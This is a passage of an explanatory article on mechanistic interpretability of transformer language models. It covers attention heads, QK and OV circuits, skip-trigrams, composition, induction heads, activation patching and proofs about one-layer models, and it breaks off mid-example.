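# Explaining transformer language models by circuits of attention heads

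## Transformers, attention heads and circuit explanations

A transformer is the neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good, but nobody designs the method that the weights end up implementing. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out that method by examining the inside of the network. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They started with models of two layers or fewer, which they explained in terms of attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another, and circuits, small groups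 of parts that together carry out a recognisable operation. Other researchers have since tried to explain much larger models in the same way.

### From a sentence to a prediction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a competent model continues with "Rome". The model here is a decoder-only transformer of the GPT type, which predicts text from left to right.

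The text is first split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models Elhage and colleagues studied). The split can depend on spaces. For example, "Ralph" may be one token after a space but two tokens, "R" and "alph", without one. Suppose each of the four words in the prompt is a single token.

An embedding table then turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that each position carries through the model. The layers come in pairs of an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. GPT-3 has 96 such pairs. Each layer computes a vector from the residual stream and adds it back in. No layer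 overwrites the residual stream, although a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

An MLP layer multiplies the vector at one position by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve facts.

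After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position, the one above "in", by an unembedding matrix. This gives each vocabulary entry a score, called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If the vocabulary had only three entries, with logits of 5 for "Rome", 4 for "the" and 1 for "Paris", their probabilities would be 72, 27 and 1 per cent.

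If all the layers were removed, the embedding and unembedding would still produce a prediction, but it would depend only on the last token. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path and found that it helps to store pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". When the last token is "in", the direct path can do little more than predict words that often follow "in". To predict "Rome", the model has to move information from the position of "Colosseum" to the position of "in", and only attention heads can do this.

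### Inside an attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side. Each head computes a query from the vector at the current position, and a key and a value from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. The dot product of the query with a key gives a single number, the attention score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one: scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In one formula, the output of a head at position *t* is

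$$
h_t=\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,W_O W_V\,x_s,\qquad A_{t,s}=\operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)
$$

where *x* is the residual stream at a position, the four *W* are matrices learned in training, and *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128.

The matrices fall into two pairs. W_Q and W_K occur only together and determine where the head attends; Elhage and colleagues call this pair the QK circuit. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes once it attends somewhere. The two circuits can be separated by running a model once, recording all its attention weights, and running it again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, which has no MLP layers, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

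The output of an attention layer is a sum of separate contributions from its heads. Textbook descriptions obscure this by stacking the results of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can cut this matrix into blocks, one for each head. Multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding up the products gives exactly the same output. The final residual stream is therefore the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added. Because the unembedding is also a matrix multiplication, a researcher can split the logit of "Rome" into a share for each part of the model.

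Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it (layer normalisation), so the shares add up only if the scale is held fixed. The parts of the sum also depend on one another. A head in layer 10 computes its queries, keys and values from a vector that already contains the output of heads in layers 1 to 9. This use of one head's output by another is called composition, and it causes most of the difficulty. In many newer models, several heads share keys and values, or each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLP blocks, but the layers still add their outputs to a common stream.

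### From attention maps to circuits

Before 2021, many researchers took heat maps of attention weights to show which words in a text had produced an output. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this reading in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with one attention mechanism on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither expectation held consistently. For one hostile film review, the trained model put heavy weight on "waste". When Jain and Wallace constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, the output stayed at 0.01, a firmly negative score. Serrano and Smith (2019) also altered the weights of trained text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and concluded that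 attention is a noisy guide to what matters.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to Jain and Wallace's method, which detached the attention weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones separately for every text. With that much freedom, finding other weights that give the same output is hardly surprising. Such weights show that attention is not the only possible explanation, but an explanation need not be the only one. Some of the test cases were also poor. On a news-classification task, forcing the weights to be uniform lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention contributed little there. Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to predict the same outputs with different attention, and used the resulting weights to guide a simpler classifier of film reviews. The classifier scored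 0.700 with these weights and 0.905 with the original ones, so the original weights evidently held some real information about the words.

For transformers, the most damaging point came from *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020). A model attends to vectors, which may already contain information from other words. After ten layers, the vector at "is" may hold a lot of information about the Colosseum, so heavy attention to that position is weak evidence about the word "is" itself. The heat map also shows only the result of the QK circuit, not what the OV circuit copies or which later parts of the model use the copy. Bastings and Filippova recommended other methods for ranking input words, but granted that attention's role inside a model was a fair subject of study.

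The circuits programme took up that subject, beginning with image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a subgraph of a neural network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. They traced, for example, how a network builds a car detector from window detectors at the top of an image patch and wheel detectors at the bottom. They promised testable claims, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. These claims are narrow, however, because a statement about a few connections covers far less than a statement about what a model does.

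In a transformer circuit, the nodes may be heads, MLP layers or features, and the edges are the paths from one node's output to another node. Barez and colleagues distinguish two easily confused uses of the word "circuit". Some researchers look for the parts that sustain an ability across a set of prompts, while others trace how a model reached its answer to a single prompt. A circuit of the second kind may be quite accurate for that prompt without explaining how the model answers any other.

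In this literature, a feature is a direction in a model's internal vectors that represents something identifiable, such as "this text is in French". Olah and colleagues found that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features: one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. In the same network, one layer has a neuron dedicated to detecting cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. This arrangement, which they called superposition, lets a network hold more features than it has neurons, and it does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. The residual stream also has few dimensions for the information it carries. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding MLP layers outnumber the stream's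 dimensions by about 100 to 1. Researchers therefore can't assume that a neuron or a head has a single function, and they now train auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features.

### Ablation, patching and three grades of claim

Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its output to zero, or to its average over many texts, while the rest of the model runs as usual. If the logit of the right answer falls, the part was helping to produce that answer on that prompt.

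Activation patching replaces a part's output on one prompt with the same part's output on another, such as "The Louvre is in". If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the part carries some of the information that differs between the prompts.

If, in the earlier example with a three-word vocabulary, one head adds 3 to the logit of "Rome" and later layers do not react to changes in that head, ablating it lowers the logit from 5 to 2 and the probability of "Rome" from 72 to 11 per cent. Patching in the head's output from the Louvre prompt instead lowers the logit of "Rome" by 3 and raises that of "Paris" by 3, which leaves "Paris" ahead of "Rome" by 4 to 2. Had the logit of "Rome" started at 10, the same ablation would have lowered its probability by only about five percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that an extra 2 logits can add 1 percentage point of probability or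 40, depending on the starting point. They prefer to measure the gap between the logits of the right and wrong answers, as do Zhang and Nanda (2023) in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. A weakness of this measure is that the gap also widens when a change only lowers the logit of the wrong answer.

The results of patching also depend on its direction. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. Patching activations from a run on random words into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the answer, whether the patch is applied to the head or the neuron. In the opposite direction, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize", but patching the head alone does not, because "Peace" is still missing from the random words.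 A researcher who ran only the second experiment would miss the head.

Claims about heads come in three grades, which papers easily confuse. The weakest is that a head shows a pattern, such as attending to the previous token on most texts. Observing the head's attention is enough to establish this. A stronger claim is that the head matters for a behaviour, which requires evidence from an intervention such as ablation or patching. The strongest is that a mechanism explains the behaviour. Such a claim has to state what the head reads, what it writes, which later parts use the result and how the answer follows, and it should hold for inputs and edits that nobody has yet tried. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) separates claims in a similar way, using the standard distinctions of causal inference. According to the paper, ablating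 a circuit supports a claim about the effect of that ablation on the prompts tested, but does not show that the circuit is the only one that would fit the results.

An attention head can be important to a computation without playing the role that ablation and restoration tests suggest. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, adds and subtracts clock times. Ablating a set of five heads cut the log-probability of the right answers by 1.875, against at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. After the ablation, restoring the normal output of the leading head over the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. To test whether this head's output makes the rest of the model add, Quirke moved it from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it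 rose by 1.338 in a control where the output came from a prompt that, like the target, required subtraction. The head was therefore carrying general context, not an instruction to add. Quirke ran the full test on only about half of the combinations of model and task, and a portable "add" signal may exist somewhere else in the model.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning is the behaviour that researchers have most wanted to explain with attention heads. It is a model's ability to use its input text without any change to its weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) noted in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the term covers two different things.

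In few-shot learning, the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one. Given "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:", for example, the model has to continue with "chien". Researchers measure few-shot learning by the model's accuracy on a chosen set of tasks.

The other is the general tendency of models to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the average loss at the 500th token with that at the 50th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 10 per cent at the 50th position and 15 per cent at the 500th, its loss falls from 2.30 to 1.90, a token-loss difference of 0.40. The sign varies between papers. Olsson and colleagues subtract the early loss from the late one, so more learning gives a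 more negative number, while Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, subtract the late loss from the early one.

Olsson and colleagues chose the loss measure because it does not depend on anyone's choice of tasks, and they acknowledged that it does not isolate particular behaviours. It correlates with few-shot accuracy on average, but the two can differ. A model that only repeats names and phrases from earlier in a document will predict late tokens better. Induction heads do this kind of repeating by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the logit of the token that followed it. Translating "dog" into French requires more than repetition, because "chien" does not appear in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt measured both quantities while disabling heads, and they attribute few-shot learning mainly to a different group, function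 vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples share.

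## Reading the weights of attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues chose models small enough to write out as equations. The models had zero, one or two attention layers, usually with 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, and took up to 2,048 tokens as input. Leaving out MLP layers simplified the models drastically, since these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it made the algebra possible. Once the attention weights are fixed, every remaining step is linear, so one can multiply the matrices of successive layers together.

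Two other simplifications matter less. The equations leave out biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output. This loses nothing, because weights can do the same job if one dimension of the residual stream always equals one. The equations also leave out layer normalisation, which the trained models use. Most of its steps are fixed linear operations that one can merge into the neighbouring weights, but it also rescales by an amount that varies from token to token. This rescaling changes how much each path through the model contributes, so the weights alone don't allow a fair comparison of paths that pass through different layers.

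### No layers: which token follows which

Write the token at position *t* as a one-hot vector *u*, a list with a 1 in that token's place and a 0 in every other. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, the logits of a model with no layers are

$$
\ell_t = W_U W_E\,u_t
$$

This is the direct path on its own, and it can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows another. If "York" follows "New" 20 times as often as "cars" does, the logit of "York" after "New" should be higher than that of "cars" by ln 20, or about 3.

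The product W_U W_E is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 2.5 billion entries. Because the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, the product can only approximate the true bigram table. Despite its name, the unembedding is not the inverse of the embedding. If it were, the product would be the identity matrix, and the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

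### One layer: skip-trigrams

Adding one attention layer adds the output of each head to the residual stream before the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues multiply out the brackets, a step they call path expansion:

$$
\ell_t = W_U\Big(W_E u_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}W^h_{OV}W_E u_s\Big)
= \underbrace{W_UW_E}_{\text{direct path}}u_t+\sum_h\sum_{s\le t}A^h_{t,s}\,\underbrace{W_UW^h_{OV}W_E}_{\text{OV circuit}}\,u_s
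$$

Here W_OV is the product W_O W_V. The first form follows the order in which the model computes. The second is a sum of complete paths from an input token to the logits: the direct path, which is the same as the zero-layer model, and one path through each head. With 12 heads, the sum has 13 terms, and one can study each separately.

The attention weights A come from a softmax over scores, which one can expand down to the tokens in the same way:

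$$
\text{score}^h_{t,s}=u_t^{\top}\,\underbrace{W_E^{\top}W^h_{QK}W_E}_{\text{QK circuit}}\,u_s,\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K
$$

This notation omits the usual division by the square root of the head's dimension, which one can absorb into W_QK. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) keeps the division and writes vectors as rows, so the same products appear in reverse order.

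Both circuits are now tables with a row and a column for every token. An entry in the QK table gives the score with which one token attends to another. An entry in the OV table gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another. Together the tables describe three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. A skip-trigram consists of a source token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token (the destination), and the token that the head makes more likely to come next. For example, if "Israel" appeared earlier and the current token is "K", one head raises the logit of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

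Most of the heads in the one-layer models devote much of their capacity to copying. The OV table raises the logit of the attended token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens. The QK table restricts this to places where the copied token would plausibly fit. For instance, if "lambda" has occurred earlier, a head raises its logit after a dollar sign and a backslash, where LaTeX, a typesetting language, would use it. Some heads copy words that can be tokenised in more than one way. For example, after the fragment "R", they attend to an earlier whole " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph".

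The equations above leave out position. In these models, a positional signal enters the queries and keys but never the residual stream. A few heads use it to attend mainly to the token at a fixed distance back, such as the previous token. If a model instead adds positional vectors to the residual stream, the expansion has more terms. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) splits the QK and OV circuits of a one-layer model into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions.

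Softmax depends only on differences between scores for the same query, so a score of 5 for one destination token can't be compared with a score of 3 for another. A small entry in the tables doesn't necessarily mean that a pattern is unimportant to the model, because another head may already handle it. The striking examples were also hand-picked, although Elhage and colleagues published the largest entries for several models without selecting among them.

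### The error in "keep in mind" and "keep at bay"

A head handles the three tokens of a skip-trigram in two separate steps, so no single table relates all three. The QK circuit relates the source to the destination, and the OV circuit relates the source to the output.

Suppose a head gives "keep" 0.8 of its attention when the current token is "in", and 0.6 when it is "at". Suppose also that full attention to "keep" adds 3 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". After "in", the head adds 2.4 to "mind" and 1.6 to "bay". After "at", it adds 1.8 to "mind" and 1.2 to "bay". The head therefore raises the logits for "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but also for the mistaken "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Changing the attention scales both additions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 3 to 2.

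Elhage and colleagues call such cases skip-trigram bugs and found them often in the expanded weights. The model may still avoid writing "at mind", since the direct path can favour "bay" after "at" by a wide margin. A second head would also help, because one head could attend to "keep" only from "in" and make "mind" more likely, while the other attended only from "at" and made "bay" more likely. But each head handles many skip-trigrams at once, so using another head to separate two phrases is probably not worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much these errors increase the model's loss.

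*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) treats the error as a limit of any attention head that compares tokens only in pairs. It proposes adding a term that depends on three tokens at once, which could raise "mind" for "keep" and "in" together without raising "bay". Ordinary transformers lack this term but can get around the limit with more heads or layers.

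The bug shows what the weights can reveal. Someone who saw only the model's outputs might notice a slightly raised probability for "at mind" without knowing why. The factored form of the head predicts both the error and that it will come paired with the correct phrases.

### A test for copying

Each head has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the OV circuit to look for a single number that would identify copying. A vector *v* is an eigenvector of a matrix *M* if *Mv* = *λv*, and the number *λ* is its eigenvalue. In the OV circuit, *v* is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive eigenvalue means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, if plural words have positive weights and singular words have negative ones, attending to plural words raises the logits of plural words and lowers those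 of singular words.

A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. A copying head should have mostly positive ones. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model copied to a significant degree, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables directly. The calculation takes little compute because each head passes its information through only 64 dimensions. The nonzero eigenvalues of *AB* are the same as those of *BA*, so one can reverse the order of the factors and work with a 64-by-64 matrix instead of one with 50,000 rows.

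Positive eigenvalues don't guarantee that every token copies itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the OV circuit

$$
M=\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}
$$

The matrix's eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive. Attending to the first token raises that token's logit by 4, but attending to the second (the second column) lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues always have the same sum as the diagonal entries, here 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits on average. Elhage and colleagues likewise describe the test as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

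Other definitions of copying are possible, such as counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, but none is conclusive. In slightly larger models, some heads pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps with pronouns and verb forms. This is a kind of copying, even though they don't copy any particular token. Olsson and colleagues later compared the eigenvalues with heads' behaviour in small attention-only models. They divided the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, which gives 1 when all are positive. This ratio correlated well with a separate score for whether a head's output raised the logits of the tokens it attended to.

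Elhage and colleagues compare their grasp of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, or knowing how to query a large database. The expansion is exact apart from layer normalisation, and no unknown algorithm remains in the model, but there are far too many entries for a person to keep in mind. "Understanding" here therefore means that any particular prediction can be explained, even if no short description of the whole model exists.

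### Two layers and three kinds of composition

A second attention layer does more than add another set of skip-trigrams, because its heads read a residual stream that the first layer has already written to. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) and *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) both concisely define the three ways heads in different layers can compose. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's query and changes what the later head attends to from the current position. In K-composition, it enters the keys and changes which positions match a given query. In V-composition, it enters the values and changes the information that the later head moves.

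The first two affect the attention weights. After the first layer, the vector at position *t* is the token's embedding plus the outputs of the first-layer heads, written *a*ₜ below for their sum. The score of a second-layer head is therefore

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{score}_{t,s}&=(W_Eu_t+a_t)^{\top}W_{QK}(W_Eu_s+a_s)\\
&=\underbrace{u_t^{\top}W_E^{\top}W_{QK}W_Eu_s}_{\text{tokens only}}+\underbrace{u_t^{\top}W_E^{\top}W_{QK}a_s}_{\text{K-composition}}+\underbrace{a_t^{\top}W_{QK}W_Eu_s}_{\text{Q-composition}}+\underbrace{a_t^{\top}W_{QK}a_s}_{\text{both}}
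\end{aligned}
$$

A one-layer model has only the first of these four terms. The other three let a head attend to a position because of what surrounds it, for example because a particular word comes just before it.

V-composition appears when one expands the logits. If head 1 moves information from position *r* to position *s* and head 2 moves it from *s* to *t*, the pair acts like one head that moves it from *r* to *t*. Elhage and colleagues call this pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the matrix product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. For example, two previous-token heads in succession make a virtual head that reads from two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause could also combine with one that finds the previous clause.

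With 12 heads in each layer, the logits of a two-layer model are a sum of 169 terms: the direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. Each virtual head might contribute little while all 144 together contribute a lot. One can't simply switch them off, because a virtual head exists only in the expanded equation and has no output of its own in the running model. Elhage and colleagues removed them indirectly by running the model several times on the same text:

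1. In the first run, they recorded every head's attention weights. They forced the model to use these weights in all later runs.
2. In the second run, they saved each head's output but added zeros to the residual stream in its place. The logits then came from the direct path alone.
3. In the third run, they added the outputs saved in the second run. Those outputs had been computed from the bare embeddings, so the logits now contained the direct path and the single heads, without any virtual heads.
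4. In the fourth run, they added the outputs saved in the third. In a two-layer model this restores the virtual heads and so the complete model.

The fall in loss from one run to the next measures what each group of terms adds. The virtual heads added little in this model, and the second-layer heads mattered most among the single heads. The recorded attention weights already contain the effects of Q- and K-composition, so the test leaves both in place and does not measure their importance. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models. The number of virtual heads grows with the square of the number of layers, and they suit small tasks, such as passing on whether a text is in the past tense, for which a head with 64 dimensions would be wasteful.

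### The induction circuit

In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, K-composition mainly formed induction heads. Each relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which writes into each position the identity of the token just before it. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with these stored identities and attends where they match. Its OV circuit then copies the token found there.

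Take the sequence A B C A and ask what comes next. Suppose the residual stream has separate room for each position's own token and for its predecessor. Suppose also that a match scores 5, anything else scores 0, and the OV circuit multiplies what it copies by 4. Ignoring the direct path and all other heads, the whole circuit is

$$
\text{score}_{t,s}=5\,u_t\cdot u_{s-1},\qquad \ell_t=4\sum_{s\le t}A_{t,s}\,u_s
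$$

From the last A, the scores and attention weights are as follows.

| Position | Token | Stored predecessor | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The head adds 4 × 0.980 = 3.92 to B's logit, 0.05 to A's, since A occurs twice, and 0.03 to C's. B therefore gets a probability of about 0.96 among the three tokens.

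Ablating the previous-token head removes the stored predecessor from every position, so all four scores become 0 and the induction head spreads its attention evenly. The logits become 2 for A and 1 each for B and C, and the probability of B drops to 0.21. A single layer can't avoid this outcome, because the key at position 2 would contain only B and its position, with no information about the A before it.

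The comparison works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training, whereas a one-layer copying head depends on learned statistics about which tokens plausibly follow which. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where language statistics are useless. The induction heads still attended to the tokens that would come next if the sequence repeated. On text with no earlier match, they attended to a special token at the start and had almost no effect.

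Attention maps of this circuit are partly misleading. On many tokens, the induction head's map explains the prediction fairly well, because the head raised the logit of the token it attended to. But the previous-token head's map does not show that this head determined where the induction head would attend. Methods based on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to very small changes in the input, can also miss this effect. When B already receives 0.98 of the attention, a slight change in its score moves the attention by only about 0.02 per unit of score, compared with a maximum of 0.25. These methods would therefore attribute little of the prediction to the first A, even though the prediction depends on it.

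### Evidence from the weights, and a correction

If induction heads work this way, their OV circuits should copy, and the path from the stored predecessor through the head's QK circuit should match identical tokens. Both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted all the heads by these two measures, and the induction heads clustered in the corner where both were highest. Because they had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, they considered whether the check was circular. But the selection did not guarantee either result, since a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues and the OV circuits did not have to copy.

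To measure the strength of the connections, they had calculated a composition score for each pair of heads. For K-composition it is

$$
\frac{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}{\lVert W^{h_2}_{QK}\rVert_F\,\lVert W^{h_1}_{OV}\rVert_F}
$$

where h₁ is the earlier head, h₂ is the later one, and the Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head reads from the directions into which the earlier head writes. For Q-composition one transposes W_QK, and for V-composition one replaces it with the later head's W_OV. They also subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would give. The published diagram showed significant composition only between one first-layer head and several induction heads, all of it K-composition.

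That diagram was wrong. Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later explained that their software had rearranged the factors of the matrix product to save time. This is valid when calculating eigenvalues, but it can change a Frobenius norm, because *AB* can be zero when *BA* is not. The software had accidentally measured how much an induction head builds its query from the same directions that the previous-token head writes to. This number is naturally high for a working induction circuit, so the diagram highlighted that circuit and hid other composition. The corrected diagram shows the same strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The circuit is therefore less simple than the first version suggested, but the error did not affect the eigenvalue check, the test of virtual heads, or anything else outside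 this diagram.

A head that matches several recent tokens can distinguish between continuations that a single-token match leaves tied. In the sequence A B C … D B E … A B, matching on B alone leaves C and E tied, while matching on both A and B favours C. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a set of hand-constructed weights that does this. Several first-layer heads each copy a token from a different distance, and one second-layer head compares the recent tokens with those that preceded each candidate. The query must also contain the token before the current one, so the comparison combines Q-composition with K-composition. If each matching token adds 5 to the score, C gets about 148 times as much attention as E. The construction shows that two layers are enough for such matching, but not that training will produce these weights.

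### A second way to build an induction head

Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a different induction circuit in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that adds positional vectors directly to the residual stream. They called its mechanism pointer arithmetic. On A B C A, an earlier head attends from the last A to the first one and copies its *position*, 1. The induction head reads this position into its query, shifts it forward by one and attends to position 2, which holds B. The copying step is the same as before, but this circuit changes the query, by Q-composition, whereas the first changes the keys, by K-composition.

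The shift is easy to perform if the positional vectors are sinusoidal. Position *p* then corresponds to pairs of numbers of the form (cos *ωp*, sin *ωp*), and moving forward by one token means rotating each pair by the angle *ω*:

$$
\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega(p+1)\\ \sin\omega(p+1)\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega&-\sin\omega\\ \sin\omega&\cos\omega\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\omega p\\ \sin\omega p\end{pmatrix}
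$$

The rotation matrix is the same for every *p*, so the head's weights can contain it. The attention-only models could not use this circuit in the same form, because their residual stream holds no positional vectors to copy. The same applies to models with rotary position encoding, a common method that rotates the queries and keys within each head.

The two circuits produce the same attention pattern, which is one reason Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier match (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). This definition is easy to apply to large models, where MLP layers make the weights hard to read, but a head can meet it without anyone having traced its circuit. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the earlier paper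 had fully reverse-engineered only one induction head. They had since done others, but could not yet do so in models with MLP layers. Their claim that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models therefore relies mostly on other kinds of evidence.

### Reading the weights of larger models

In larger models, even the composition score becomes hard to use. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) applied it to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, and found that pairs of heads known from earlier experiments to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 components, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. This made the links much clearer. One component of a head in layer 8 composed with a head in layer 9 far more strongly than its other components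 did, scoring five standard deviations above the average.

Such components also affected the model's behaviour. The layer-9 head helps GPT-2 choose between two names by attending to the right one, and earlier heads steer it away from the wrong one. Removing the strongest component from one of these earlier heads generally reduced the layer-9 head's preference for the right name by 7 to 14 per cent. Merullo and colleagues found clear links of this kind in GPT-2's weights for Q- and V-composition, but not for K-composition. They tested K-composition on the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head, which is the best-understood circuit from the two-layer models.

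Language models can now do some of this weight reading themselves. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three four-layer character-level models with MLPs and six attention heads per layer, and removed their embeddings and unembeddings. Kundu then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the remaining weights in a Python session and asked it to name the heads that copy. In all 15 runs, its answer included the head that Kundu had measured as copying. Kundu was replicating an experiment by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra listed exactly the right copying heads in three similar models. Claude did much worse at identifying the language of the training data. It answered English in all 15 runs, although one model had been trained on Python code and another on Japanese in Latin letters.

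All the token tables in this account use the embedding and unembedding to interpret the weights. In a deep model, however, heads in the middle layers mostly read and write information that doesn't correspond to single tokens. In Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates* (July 2025), Olah restated the framework in terms of features. For a feature X, such as "this token is a colour word", he introduced prev(X), which represents that X was present at the previous token, and say(X), which makes the model produce an output that would trigger X.

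These terms can describe each head by what it converts. A previous-token head turns X into prev(X). A copying head turns X into say(X), and so does the OV circuit of an induction head. The QK circuit of an induction head gives a high score when the current position has X and the attended position has prev(X). A more elaborate QK circuit matches longer stretches of text by also comparing the token before the current one with the token two places before the attended one.

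The restatement also explains why the eigenvalue test worked in small models. Token embeddings represent the simplest features X, and the unembedding directions represent the matching say(X). A copying head links each X to its own say(X), so the large entries in a table of these features lie along the diagonal, and the eigenvalues are positive. The same reasoning applies to the path from the previous-token head into the induction head's keys, where each X should match its own prev(X). In a larger model, one would first have to find the features, and the directions for X, prev(X) and say(X) may be different transformed versions of one another.

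## Proofs and small models trained on artificial tasks

Nobody knows the best possible way to predict ordinary text, so researchers who trace a circuit in a language model have no correct answer to compare it with. With an artificial task they have one, because they write the rule that generates the sequences and can calculate how well a perfect predictor would do. If the rule is simple enough, they can also prove how large a model must be to follow it, or how long training will take.

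### Why induction needs two layers

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the job of an induction head precisely. For each token in the input, the model must find the most recent earlier copy of that token and output the token that followed it, or a special symbol if there is no earlier copy. As the A B C A example showed, a single attention layer has trouble with this because the attention score between two tokens depends only on those tokens and their positions.

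The proof uses a puzzle about two people. Alice has a string of *k* bits. Bob has a number *i* and wants to know the *i*-th bit, but only Alice may send a message, and she doesn't know *i*. She has to send at least *k* bits, because with fewer, two different strings would produce the same message. Now suppose that both of them have a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They form a sequence in which Alice's bits alternate with markers from Bob, who puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. A final "?" completes it. If Alice's bits are 1011 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is as follows, with Alice's bits in bold:

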